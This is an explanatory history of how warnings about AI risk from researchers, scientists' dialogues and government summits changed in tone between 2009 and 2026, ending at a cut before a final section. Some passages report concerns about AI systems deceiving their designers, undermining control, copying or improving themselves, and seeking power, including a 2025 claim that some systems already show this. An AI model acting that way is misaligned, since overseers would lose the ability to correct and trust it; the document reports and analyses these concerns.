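# How expert warnings about AI risk changed in tone, 2009 to 2026

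## What a change of tone is and how it can be recognised

Since 2009, researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI), and later the heads of the companies that sell it, have told the public what harm it might do. Their early statements were mostly reassuring or hopeful, and many of the later ones are alarmed. In April 2023 the journalist Joshua Brustein illustrated the shift in *AI Is Moving Fast Enough to Break Things. Sound Familiar?* (Bloomberg, 2023; also in Bloomberg Businessweek, 2023). He compared documents from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The institute had gathered AI experts in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and published an open letter about research priorities. Brustein called the tone of the 2015 documents "predominantly upbeat" and picked out a line about ending disease and poverty. He called the institute's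 March 2023 letter "well, different". That letter described an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories and called for an immediate pause in the most advanced research.

Both letters came from the same institute, so a difference between organisations cannot explain the contrast. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute who attended the 2015 meeting and helped to draft the 2023 letter, told Brustein that he remembered the earlier mood as positive and collegial. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said.

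Still, two letters, both from the Future of Life Institute, are limited evidence for a history. The 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, closes with the hope of "a long AI summer". The signatories of the 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, include the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute to prevent an AI catastrophe. Its upbeat tone is therefore poor evidence that the people who signed it were optimistic.

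### The warnings of 2014

Musk and Hawking had spoken far more darkly months before. In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). The longer quotation in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a post from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), is a little softer. Musk began with "If I had to guess" and was inclined towards some regulatory oversight, perhaps international.

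Hawking went further that December, saying in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The same report included a milder view from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

Bostrom supplied the longest argument, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015) explained in a review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, that Bostrom thought catastrophe the likely default if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. His case rests on two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not care about people. The second is that some intermediate goals, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources,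 would help a machine achieve whatever final goal it had, and pursuing them could bring it into conflict with people. Bostrom thought it reasonable to give human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and he considered both extremely good outcomes and extinction possible. His best-known image, which appears in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, is darker. In it, people facing a runaway growth of machine intelligence are "like small children playing with a bomb". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher in Montreal, was unconvinced in 2015. He thought AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall" because the problems grow exponentially harder.

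None of the three men with the most famous warnings was an AI researcher. This fits the recollection of Bart Selman, a computer scientist who co-chaired a 2009 panel of the field's professional association. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that warnings at the time came from outside AI and seemed alarmist to people within it. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel's members doubted the radical scenarios and wanted the public to know it. Five years later, Selman saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. The starting point therefore depends on which experts one follows. Leading AI researchers moved from comfort towards concern, whereas Bostrom was already writing about human extinction in 2002.

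### Who counts as an expert

Four groups speak as experts in this record. Academic AI researchers know how the systems work and usually have no product to sell. Company researchers and executives see unreleased systems first, and have money and reputation at stake. Safety specialists study how AI could do severe harm and how to prevent it, often at small non-profits. Trained forecasters put probabilities on future events and have track records others can score, though most of them do not work on AI. The groups overlap. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, signed the 2015 letter as a member of both the University of Toronto and Google. Hawking belonged to none of these groups, and neither did Musk in 2014, before he helped found the AI company OpenAI, so their warnings were widely heard but came from outside the field.

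News reports of what "experts" think about AI risk can depend on which experts the journalist calls. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with the ideas worried least about catastrophe. The survey cannot establish whether reading about safety makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read about it.

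### The terms of the debate

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* first defined existential risk, in 2002, as an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition covers human extinction and also a future in which people survive but can never again shape their own affairs. A writer who moves from "existential" to "extinction" therefore names a narrower and starker outcome.

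One route to such an outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Alignment is the attempt to prevent this by making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The idea predates the word's popularity. The 2015 letter contains the demand that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" but never uses the term "alignment", so a search of old documents for that term alone would miss it.

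Three further terms describe how capable AI might become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. OpenAI instead defines it as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A system could meet that definition and still lack some ordinary human ability. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability when AI systems do the research that improves AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would become smart enough to make themselves smarter.

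A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People use it for different outcomes and periods, so two people who give a P(doom) are often estimating different things. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard discussion of that book. Its organisers asked for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development went on unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 60% to that question and 10% to the same question without that condition.

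Pacing, the newest of these terms, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean "halting model training or technical progress".

### Five features of tone

Tone is how a text presents AI risk. Five features are enough to compare most texts: the balance of benefit and harm, the worst outcome named, how soon it might come, how confident the writers are, and what they ask for. For example, a hopeful writer might write, "Over the coming decades AI will probably help to cure many diseases, and more research would prevent the occasional accident." An alarmed one might write, "AI will almost certainly escape our control within five years and kill everyone, so governments must stop its development now."

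| Feature | Hopeful sentence | Alarmed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of benefit and harm | Cures first, harm as an afterthought | Harm only |
| Worst outcome named | An occasional accident | The death of everyone |
| How soon | No date for the accident; decades for the cures | Within five years |
| Confidence | "Probably" | "Almost certainly" |
| Request | More research | A government ban |

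Few texts are consistent in tone, so a single score of "positive" or "negative" would miss the mixture. In May 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk of AI (Goudarzi, 2023). They gave no date or probability, and asked only that the world treat the matter as a priority. A 2025 statement, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, went much further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Amodei's 2026 essay opens with cures for most major diseases but later calls for slower development, so a reader who judged it by its first paragraph would consider it hopeful.

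Tone also does not have to follow the level of danger. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on an earlier essay by Amodei, in which he wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that a story of opportunity had since replaced it. He thought this change was unfortunate because the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". If he was right, public discussion became more optimistic as the risk increased.

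Tone is also different from a frame, which is a shared interpretation of what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. Brustein noticed a change in both. The danger that self-interested technology companies would dominate the field, which seemed obvious to him by 2023, appears nowhere in the 2015 documents. The problem had changed from one that researchers were to solve into a race in which the companies had to stop. Scholars also sort AI coverage by frame. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a news study that proposed four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks and "effective accelerationism", the belief that faster technological progress is the best course.

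### Four reasons why public tone can change

A later letter may be darker than an earlier one for any of four reasons. The signatories may have changed their beliefs, different people may have signed, people may be saying openly what they already thought, or the letter may have a different purpose or audience. More than one reason can apply, and the letters alone rarely show which. Outside events, such as a leap in AI capability, affect tone through one or more of these, most simply by changing people's beliefs.

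To show that beliefs changed, a researcher has to ask the same people the same question twice, as the Harvard survey did. Among 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median probability of catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% moved up and none moved down. Of the self-described experts, none moved up and 20% moved down. This is evidence that beliefs changed, though only in a self-selected audience and over a single event. Selman's recollection covers the right people and a longer period, but it is only one person's impression of the field.

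When the speakers change, their average view can shift even if nobody has changed their mind. This is called a composition effect. Suppose eight members of a ten-person panel put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and two put it at 40%, for an average of 9.6%. If three of the members who said 2% are replaced by people who say 40%, the average rises to 21%. Detecting this effect requires a list of who spoke each time or, better, a group whose membership stays fixed. Composition effects are a serious problem for any comparison across the whole period. A professional association chose the leading AI researchers who sat on its 2009 panel, whereas 1,171 employees of AI companies themselves chose to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to slow automated AI research.

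Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement, suggested that people were saying openly what they already thought. In The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, he described the statement as a "coming-out" for leaders who had voiced their concern only in private. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes him as saying that many people in AI had such worries. His centre kept the text to 22 words for this reason, explaining on its website, in a passage quoted by Good Morning America, that severe risks can be difficult to voice. However, Hendrycks had good reason to present worry as widespread, and his claim needs evidence from before the announcement, such as private letters, anonymous surveys or early papers. Amodei offers a case that others can check.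 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016 and links to a paper from that year.

Purpose and audience are the easiest of the four to overlook. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 newspaper article by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, praised the potential benefits of AI in nearly the same words as the 2015 letter. Both texts call them "huge", on the grounds that civilisation is a product of human intelligence. But the article then warns that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, while the letter calls for research. Hawking and Russell signed that letter, and Tegmark was its contact for questions. All three seem unlikely to have become more optimistic within a year, particularly as Hawking spoke to the BBC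 only weeks before the letter appeared. A likelier explanation is that a newspaper article has to catch the public's attention, whereas the letter had to win over working AI researchers.

Evidence about purpose comes from pairs of texts like these, or from asking the signers. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signers of the 2023 pause letter about their motives, and each interviewee read and approved the account of their views. This protects against misquotation but also lets people tidy up their reasons. Critics suspected a self-interested purpose behind the extinction statement, and one called it "self-serving hype" in Popular Science. What companies did after signing is better evidence on that charge than interviews, which are unlikely to settle it.

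### Timeline, 2009 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | A panel of leading AI researchers meets at Asilomar, California, and doubts the radical scenarios | Horvitz and Selman |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; Musk and Hawking warn of a threat to human existence | Brundage; BBC |
| January 2015 | Experts meet in Puerto Rico; an open letter recommends research on beneficial AI | Bloomberg Businessweek |
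| 2016 | Amodei joins early technical work on AI's risks | Amodei |
| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a pause in the most advanced AI research | Bloomberg Businessweek |
| May 2023 | Heads of AI companies sign a statement on the risk of extinction | Goudarzi |
| Autumn 2025 | A broad coalition calls for a prohibition on superintelligence | Center for AI Safety |
| January 2026 | Amodei warns that talk of opportunity has displaced talk of danger | SiliconANGLE |
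| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask for tools to pace automated AI research | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower development; OpenAI's chief scientist doubts that maximum speed can responsibly last | Amodei; Axios |
| November 2026 | Amodei proposes principles for AI legislation | Amodei |

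## Meetings of AI researchers since 2009

AI researchers held at least eight meetings on the long-term risks of their work between 2009 and 2026, and a public document followed each one. Group documents help trace a change of tone because one unusually alarmed or relaxed scientist cannot dominate them. But the organisers, guests and intended readers also changed from one meeting to the next.

### The AAAI panel of 2009

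The 2009 panel began as a response to alarm outside the field. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned it as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the professional society for AI researchers. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said computer scientists would have to make some sort of assessment sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He thought technologists were starting to replace religion, with ideas that resembled the Rapture.

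AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, 19 of whom met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was among them. One subgroup examined popular fears about the pace and control of AI, another examined shorter-term problems, and a third examined ethics and law.

Horvitz and Selman, the panel's co-chairs, reported that August that members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. They described forecasts of both utopia and catastrophe as radical visions that distracted the public from ordinary uses of AI. Slow progress in the field helps to explain their calm. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called it "somewhat disappointing in its pace". The subgroup on control proposed telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining why scientists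 felt comfortable.

This is close to the hopeful end on the five features of tone. Benefits to healthcare, transport and education come first, the dangers have no dates, and the requests are for research and public education. The worst outcome the panel took seriously was misuse by criminals or hostile governments, who might build malicious software that studied its victims for long periods and then acted in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but they wanted researchers to work on defences before one appeared.

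The panel considered the larger question open. Some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion, classify its possible forms and find out how likely each one was. Research on checking how complex systems would behave had broader support. In July, six members and the co-chairs presented the panel's discussions to other researchers in a one-hour session, listed in the programme of IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009).

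At least one panellist, David McAllester, the head of a computer science institute in Chicago, disagreed with the majority about what was possible. Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), a post by a blogger who knew several of the panellists, describes a conversation with him. McAllester was certain that computers would eventually outthink people and said that it could happen within a couple of decades. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice in automated help systems. An "AI chain reaction" would come later, in which a computer repeatedly turned itself into a better one. Most of the panel doubted that such an intelligence explosion would happen. Nothing in the post suggests that McAllester thought it dangerous. The only trace of his forecast in the panel's report is the word "overall" before "skeptical".

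Another member, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, left the meeting more worried, though about privacy rather than superintelligence. He told The New York Times that he had gone in "very optimistic" and now wanted to be more outspoken, above all about the vast amounts of data collected on people's lives.

The newspaper's account was much darker than the panel's. It opened with scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI who were debating limits on research, while Horvitz and Selman wrote in reassuring terms. The article later reported that the researchers generally discounted the idea of centralised superintelligences. A history based on press coverage alone could therefore date the experts' alarm to 2009, although most of them were then trying to calm other people.

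### Puerto Rico, 2015

The Future of Life Institute's conference in San Juan, from 2 to 5 January 2015, brought the sceptics of 2009 together with the people they had been sceptical about. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for it. Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of DeepMind, a Google-owned AI company, sat on the scientific organising committee. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media and promised not to share talks without permission, so that people would speak candidly.

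The programme had sessions on economics, how and when researchers might create human-level AI, an intelligence explosion, and law, with long afternoon breaks for discussion on the beach. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and Selman spoke in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Yudkowsky was on its panel, along with Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity. The best-known advocates of these ideas had been absent from the AAAI panel's discussions of them.

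Selman explained in his talk why many AI researchers had changed their minds in the five years since the AAAI study. His main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For decades, researchers had written programs for reasoning, planning and search assuming that some other system would describe the surroundings, but none could. Selman said that even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, drove around "blind". Once machines began to see and hear, researchers could apply those older techniques to the real world.

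Much of this progress came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on examples. Selman pointed out that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. The field had not predicted the advance, and many researchers had already abandoned neural networks. This helps explain why the 2009 panel was comfortable about the future. Its members were judging from a period of slow progress and, despite their expertise, did not foresee that it was about to end.

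Selman still saw large gaps. He doubted whether machines could handle a sentence such as "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", where the reader has to work out that "it" refers to the table. He also saw no consensus on what to do. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors a system as it runs.

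Selman listed commercial interest "at a scale never seen before in our field" as a cause of faster progress, naming Google, Facebook and Baidu, and did not include it among the problems. But Anthony Aguirre, one of the conference's local organisers, recalled in 2023 that giant companies had not yet been competing with one another. The two accounts are compatible if companies were already spending heavily but few people at the meeting saw that as a danger. Selman's slides are the better evidence because they date from the event, while Aguirre was recalling it eight years later.

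The meeting produced an open letter and a list of research priorities. Its public tone also shows in a post that CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, published the week of the letter. CRASSH called the long-term benefits great and predicted that AI would change the world for the better if people planned carefully. It was relaxed about human-level AI, writing, "Luckily, we're still decades away, or possibly even centuries." It added that nobody could assume a good outcome by default. The AAAI panel had taken comfort in the belief that radical outcomes were unlikely. CRASSH took comfort in having plenty of time, which is weaker reassurance because new results can shorten the wait.

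### The Asilomar principles, 2017

The Future of Life Institute held a follow-up conference at Asilomar in January 2017. IIIM, an AI research institute in Iceland, reported 150 participants, including Musk, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company. The organisers wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision, and their *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes in unusual detail how they looked for one.

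Before the Asilomar conference, the organisers condensed opinions from existing reports on AI into draft principles, then surveyed the guests and revised the list. At the conference, small groups discussed the drafts, added new principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. If all 150 people voted, 16 objections were enough to remove a principle.

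Most of the 23 principles adopted in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover topics such as research funding, privacy, legal transparency and shared prosperity, and the preamble promises "amazing opportunities" in the decades and centuries ahead. The darker material is in the last five, under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Principle 21 covers "catastrophic or existential risks". Principle 22 calls for strict controls on AI systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves, and Principle 23 would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. At least 90% of the conference's guests, many of them industry leaders, supported Principle 22, a rule for controlling the kind of intelligence explosion that the AAAI panel had doubted would happen eight years earlier.

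The wording of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles let researchers support them while disagreeing about the risk. Principle 21 calls for efforts against AI risks "commensurate with their expected impact", so a researcher who considers extinction almost impossible can support it and do almost nothing. Principle 19 states that there is no consensus and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it but thought it hinted at an immediate danger from superhuman AI and distracted from nearer problems, such as job losses and terrorists, which worried him much more. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported it because he wanted safety researchers to assume that AI would become as capable as possible, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case.

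The principles also addressed competition between AI developers, a worry that became central later. Under Principle 5, teams that develop AI should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. This was in 2017, six years before the institute's letter about an "out-of-control race".

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

Yoshua Bengio told the institute in 2017 that one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or maliciously. In October 2023 he helped convene a meeting on AI systems that might escape human control. The other conveners were Stuart Russell and two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. Bengio and Yao had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and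 Western scientists meet and make requests, mainly to governments.

The participants met at Ditchley Park in England shortly before the first government summit on AI safety. Their statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), reads: "we believe AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to require that powerful models be registered and independently audited, and called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Chinese version of the statement is more confident, using a word that means "will" where the English has "may". The organisers also used stronger language in their own publicity. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists preventing human extinction as one of the meeting's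 purposes, though the signed statement does not use the word "extinction".

The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It places catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes" and compares the need for cooperation with the effort to prevent nuclear war. The 24 signatories proposed five red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do:

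- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The red line on self-improvement addresses a concern that researchers had discussed at these meetings since 2009. Some members of the AAAI panel had wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, the Asilomar participants wanted strict controls on systems that could cause one, and the Beijing group wanted to forbid any step towards one without human approval. On the second day the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation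 on AI Red Lines*, though the organisers wrote that account.

In September 2024 the third dialogue met in Venice to work out how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warned of catastrophic risks that "could arrive at any time" and noted that many experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence imminently. It called for emergency plans between states and for ways to check developers' safety claims. It would also require developers of the most capable models to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that a system is safe. The statement does not use the word "existential".

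The July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai dealt with deception by AI systems. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories declared that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation whose head signed the statement, noted that it described present behaviour, whereas earlier statements had described largely future risks.

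The latest dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Its full statement appears in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University, Tsinghua AIR. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They wrote that "some damage is now likely" because preparation had lagged, and that biological attacks causing mass casualties might follow. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises alone. The statement mentions loss of control near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

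In 2009 Horvitz and Selman described the same danger of malicious software that learns, and asked for defences before anyone built it. The London signatories agreed with them about what could go wrong, but considered AI-enabled cyberattacks "already upon us".

| Meeting | Benefit and harm | Worst outcome named | How soon | Confidence | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2009 | Mostly benefit | Misuse by criminals or hostile governments | No date | Sceptical about radical outcomes | Research; public reassurance |
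| Puerto Rico, 2015 (CRASSH post) | Mostly benefit | Powerful systems that nobody fully understands | Human-level AI in decades or centuries | Sure of the benefits if people plan well | Research |
| Asilomar, 2017 | Benefit first, severe risks last | Existential risk | No date | Deliberately open | Voluntary principles |
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | Mostly harm | Existential risk | Coming decades | "May" in English, "will" in Chinese | Registration, audits, shutdown rules |
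| Beijing, 2024 | Mostly harm | Existential risk | Within our lifetimes | "May" | Five red lines |
| Venice, 2024 | Mostly harm | Catastrophe for all humanity | Any time | "Could" | Emergency plans, safety cases |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Mostly harm | AI escapes human control | Warning signs today | Firm about the present, "may" about escape | Verifiable red lines, safer design |
| London, 2026 | Mostly harm | Attacks with mass casualties | Cyber damage within a year | "Likely" | Testing, delayed release, access controls |

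From 2023 the signatories generally gave nearer dates for the dangers and became more confident, but the worst outcome they named became less extreme. The meetings' agendas explain the decline of the word "existential" after March 2024 better than any easing of the scientists' concern does. The London group met specifically to discuss AI-enabled attacks, so it had little reason to dwell on extinction. Narrower claims are also easier to check. Nobody can yet test a warning about the coming decades, but the London forecast can be checked in April 2027. The London statement is still imprecise about the stakes, however. The English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

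### Guest lists and consensus drafting

Organisers decide who comes to such meetings. Only five of the AAAI panel's 25 members are among the 79 people in the Puerto Rico conference photograph, and none of the 25 signed any of the first four dialogue statements. The contrast between 2009 and 2023 is therefore between two separate groups, and much of it could come from who took part rather than from individuals changing their views.

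The participants are not a random sample either. The Future of Life Institute calls its conferences "invite-only" in *Asilomar AI Principles*, a short page about its events. Three of the 32 signatories in Shanghai worked for the Safe AI Forum, which hosted the meeting. A researcher who thinks talk of catastrophe is nonsense is less likely to be invited to a dialogue on extreme risks, and less likely to accept.

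Comparisons within the dialogues are more reliable because the core group was stable. Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two of the organisers, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide, signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025, so new participants alone are unlikely to explain the shift from future dangers to present ones. Audience also affects tone. Russell published a newspaper warning in 2014, then signed the hopeful 2015 letter addressed to AI researchers and the far darker 2023 statement addressed to governments.

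Documents drafted by consensus leave out the most extreme opinions on both sides. The 2009 report omitted McAllester's forecast, and the Asilomar principles don't show how much Weld and Yampolskiy disagreed. These documents are therefore poor evidence of what the average participant believed, but better evidence of what the most reluctant signatory would accept, and by that measure the change is large. Signatories of the Beijing statement on catastrophic or even existential risks included the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that builds large AI models.

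## Government summits and official language

Governments held four summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, and each ended with a declaration. They warned of catastrophe in the first declaration but did not use the word "risk" in the fourth. Over roughly the same period, the scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, by contrast, went from warning about future dangers to describing present ones.

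A declaration, like the scientists' consensus statements, contains only what every signatory could accept. Its wording also depends on the host, who sets the theme and leads the drafting. A milder declaration is therefore weak evidence that anyone became less worried.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first summit, on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" but later describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the declaration. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for loss of control, but does not use the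 words "extinction" or "existential". The governments gave no dates. They called for joint research, safety testing and further summits, but not for limits on development.

Six months later, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) did not mention catastrophic harm. In it, the leaders of ten countries and the EU made safety one of three "inter-related goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity. But they also backed new AI safety institutes and annexed an agreement to cooperate on safety science. Ministers at the summit used more urgent language in a separate statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks". The leaders' language became calmer while practical safety work increased, so the wording of a declaration is a poor measure of what governments are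 doing.

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the summit's full statement, whose priorities include access to AI, open development, jobs and the environment. The signatories used seven adjectives to describe the AI they wanted, and "safe" was fifth. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, but the only risk they named was to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see.

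The fourth meeting was the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has seven themes, including science, skills and economic growth. It comes closest to discussing safety in a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", where the governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use "safety" or "harm".

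| Summit | Catastrophic harm | Safety | Opportunity and growth | Uses of "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle" | "enormous global opportunities" | 18 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | None | One of three "inter-related goals" | "address the world's greatest challenges" | 4 |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | "advancing Trust and Safety" | "opportunity for sustainable growth" | 1 |
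| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development" | 0 |

The last column gives the combined count of "risk", "risks" and "risk-based" in the body of each declaration. The Bletchley declaration is the longest of the four, but the difference in length is far too small to explain the fall in the count.

The governments' language about understanding AI risks softened between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. At Bletchley they affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

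### Who signed and who refused

Paris was the only one of the four summits where the host country's allies openly split over the statement. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, signed it, and that the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The two governments had nearly opposite complaints. A British spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

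Both countries signed in New Delhi a year later. The text relied on voluntary measures and did not mention risk, so an American administration opposed to regulation had little to object to. That is a more likely reason for its signature than a change of mind about the dangers. The change of president also matters, since Joe Biden was in office during the Bletchley and Seoul summits and Donald Trump returned three weeks before Paris.

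Changes in who signed cannot explain the whole decline, because Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU signed all four declarations. The growing number of signatories cannot fully explain it either, although larger groups usually have to settle for blander wording. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026) reports that 91 countries and organisations had endorsed the New Delhi text, but the mention of catastrophe had already been dropped in Seoul, where there were only 11 signatories, not including China.

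The hosts' aims fit the pattern better. After Bletchley's first day, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, celebrated an agreement on "the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI", according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade. India's public broadcaster celebrated a consensus on "leveraging AI for economic growth and social good" (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The New Delhi summit was also the first of these summits in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). A government whose citizens lack computing power and reliable internet access has good reason to put access first, whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

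The Swiss government plans to host the fifth summit in Geneva in the first half of 2027. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, it will focus on international law, and the United Arab Emirates will host another in 2028. If the Geneva declaration contains many legal obligations, that too will partly reflect the host's choice of subject.

### A scientific report for the same governments

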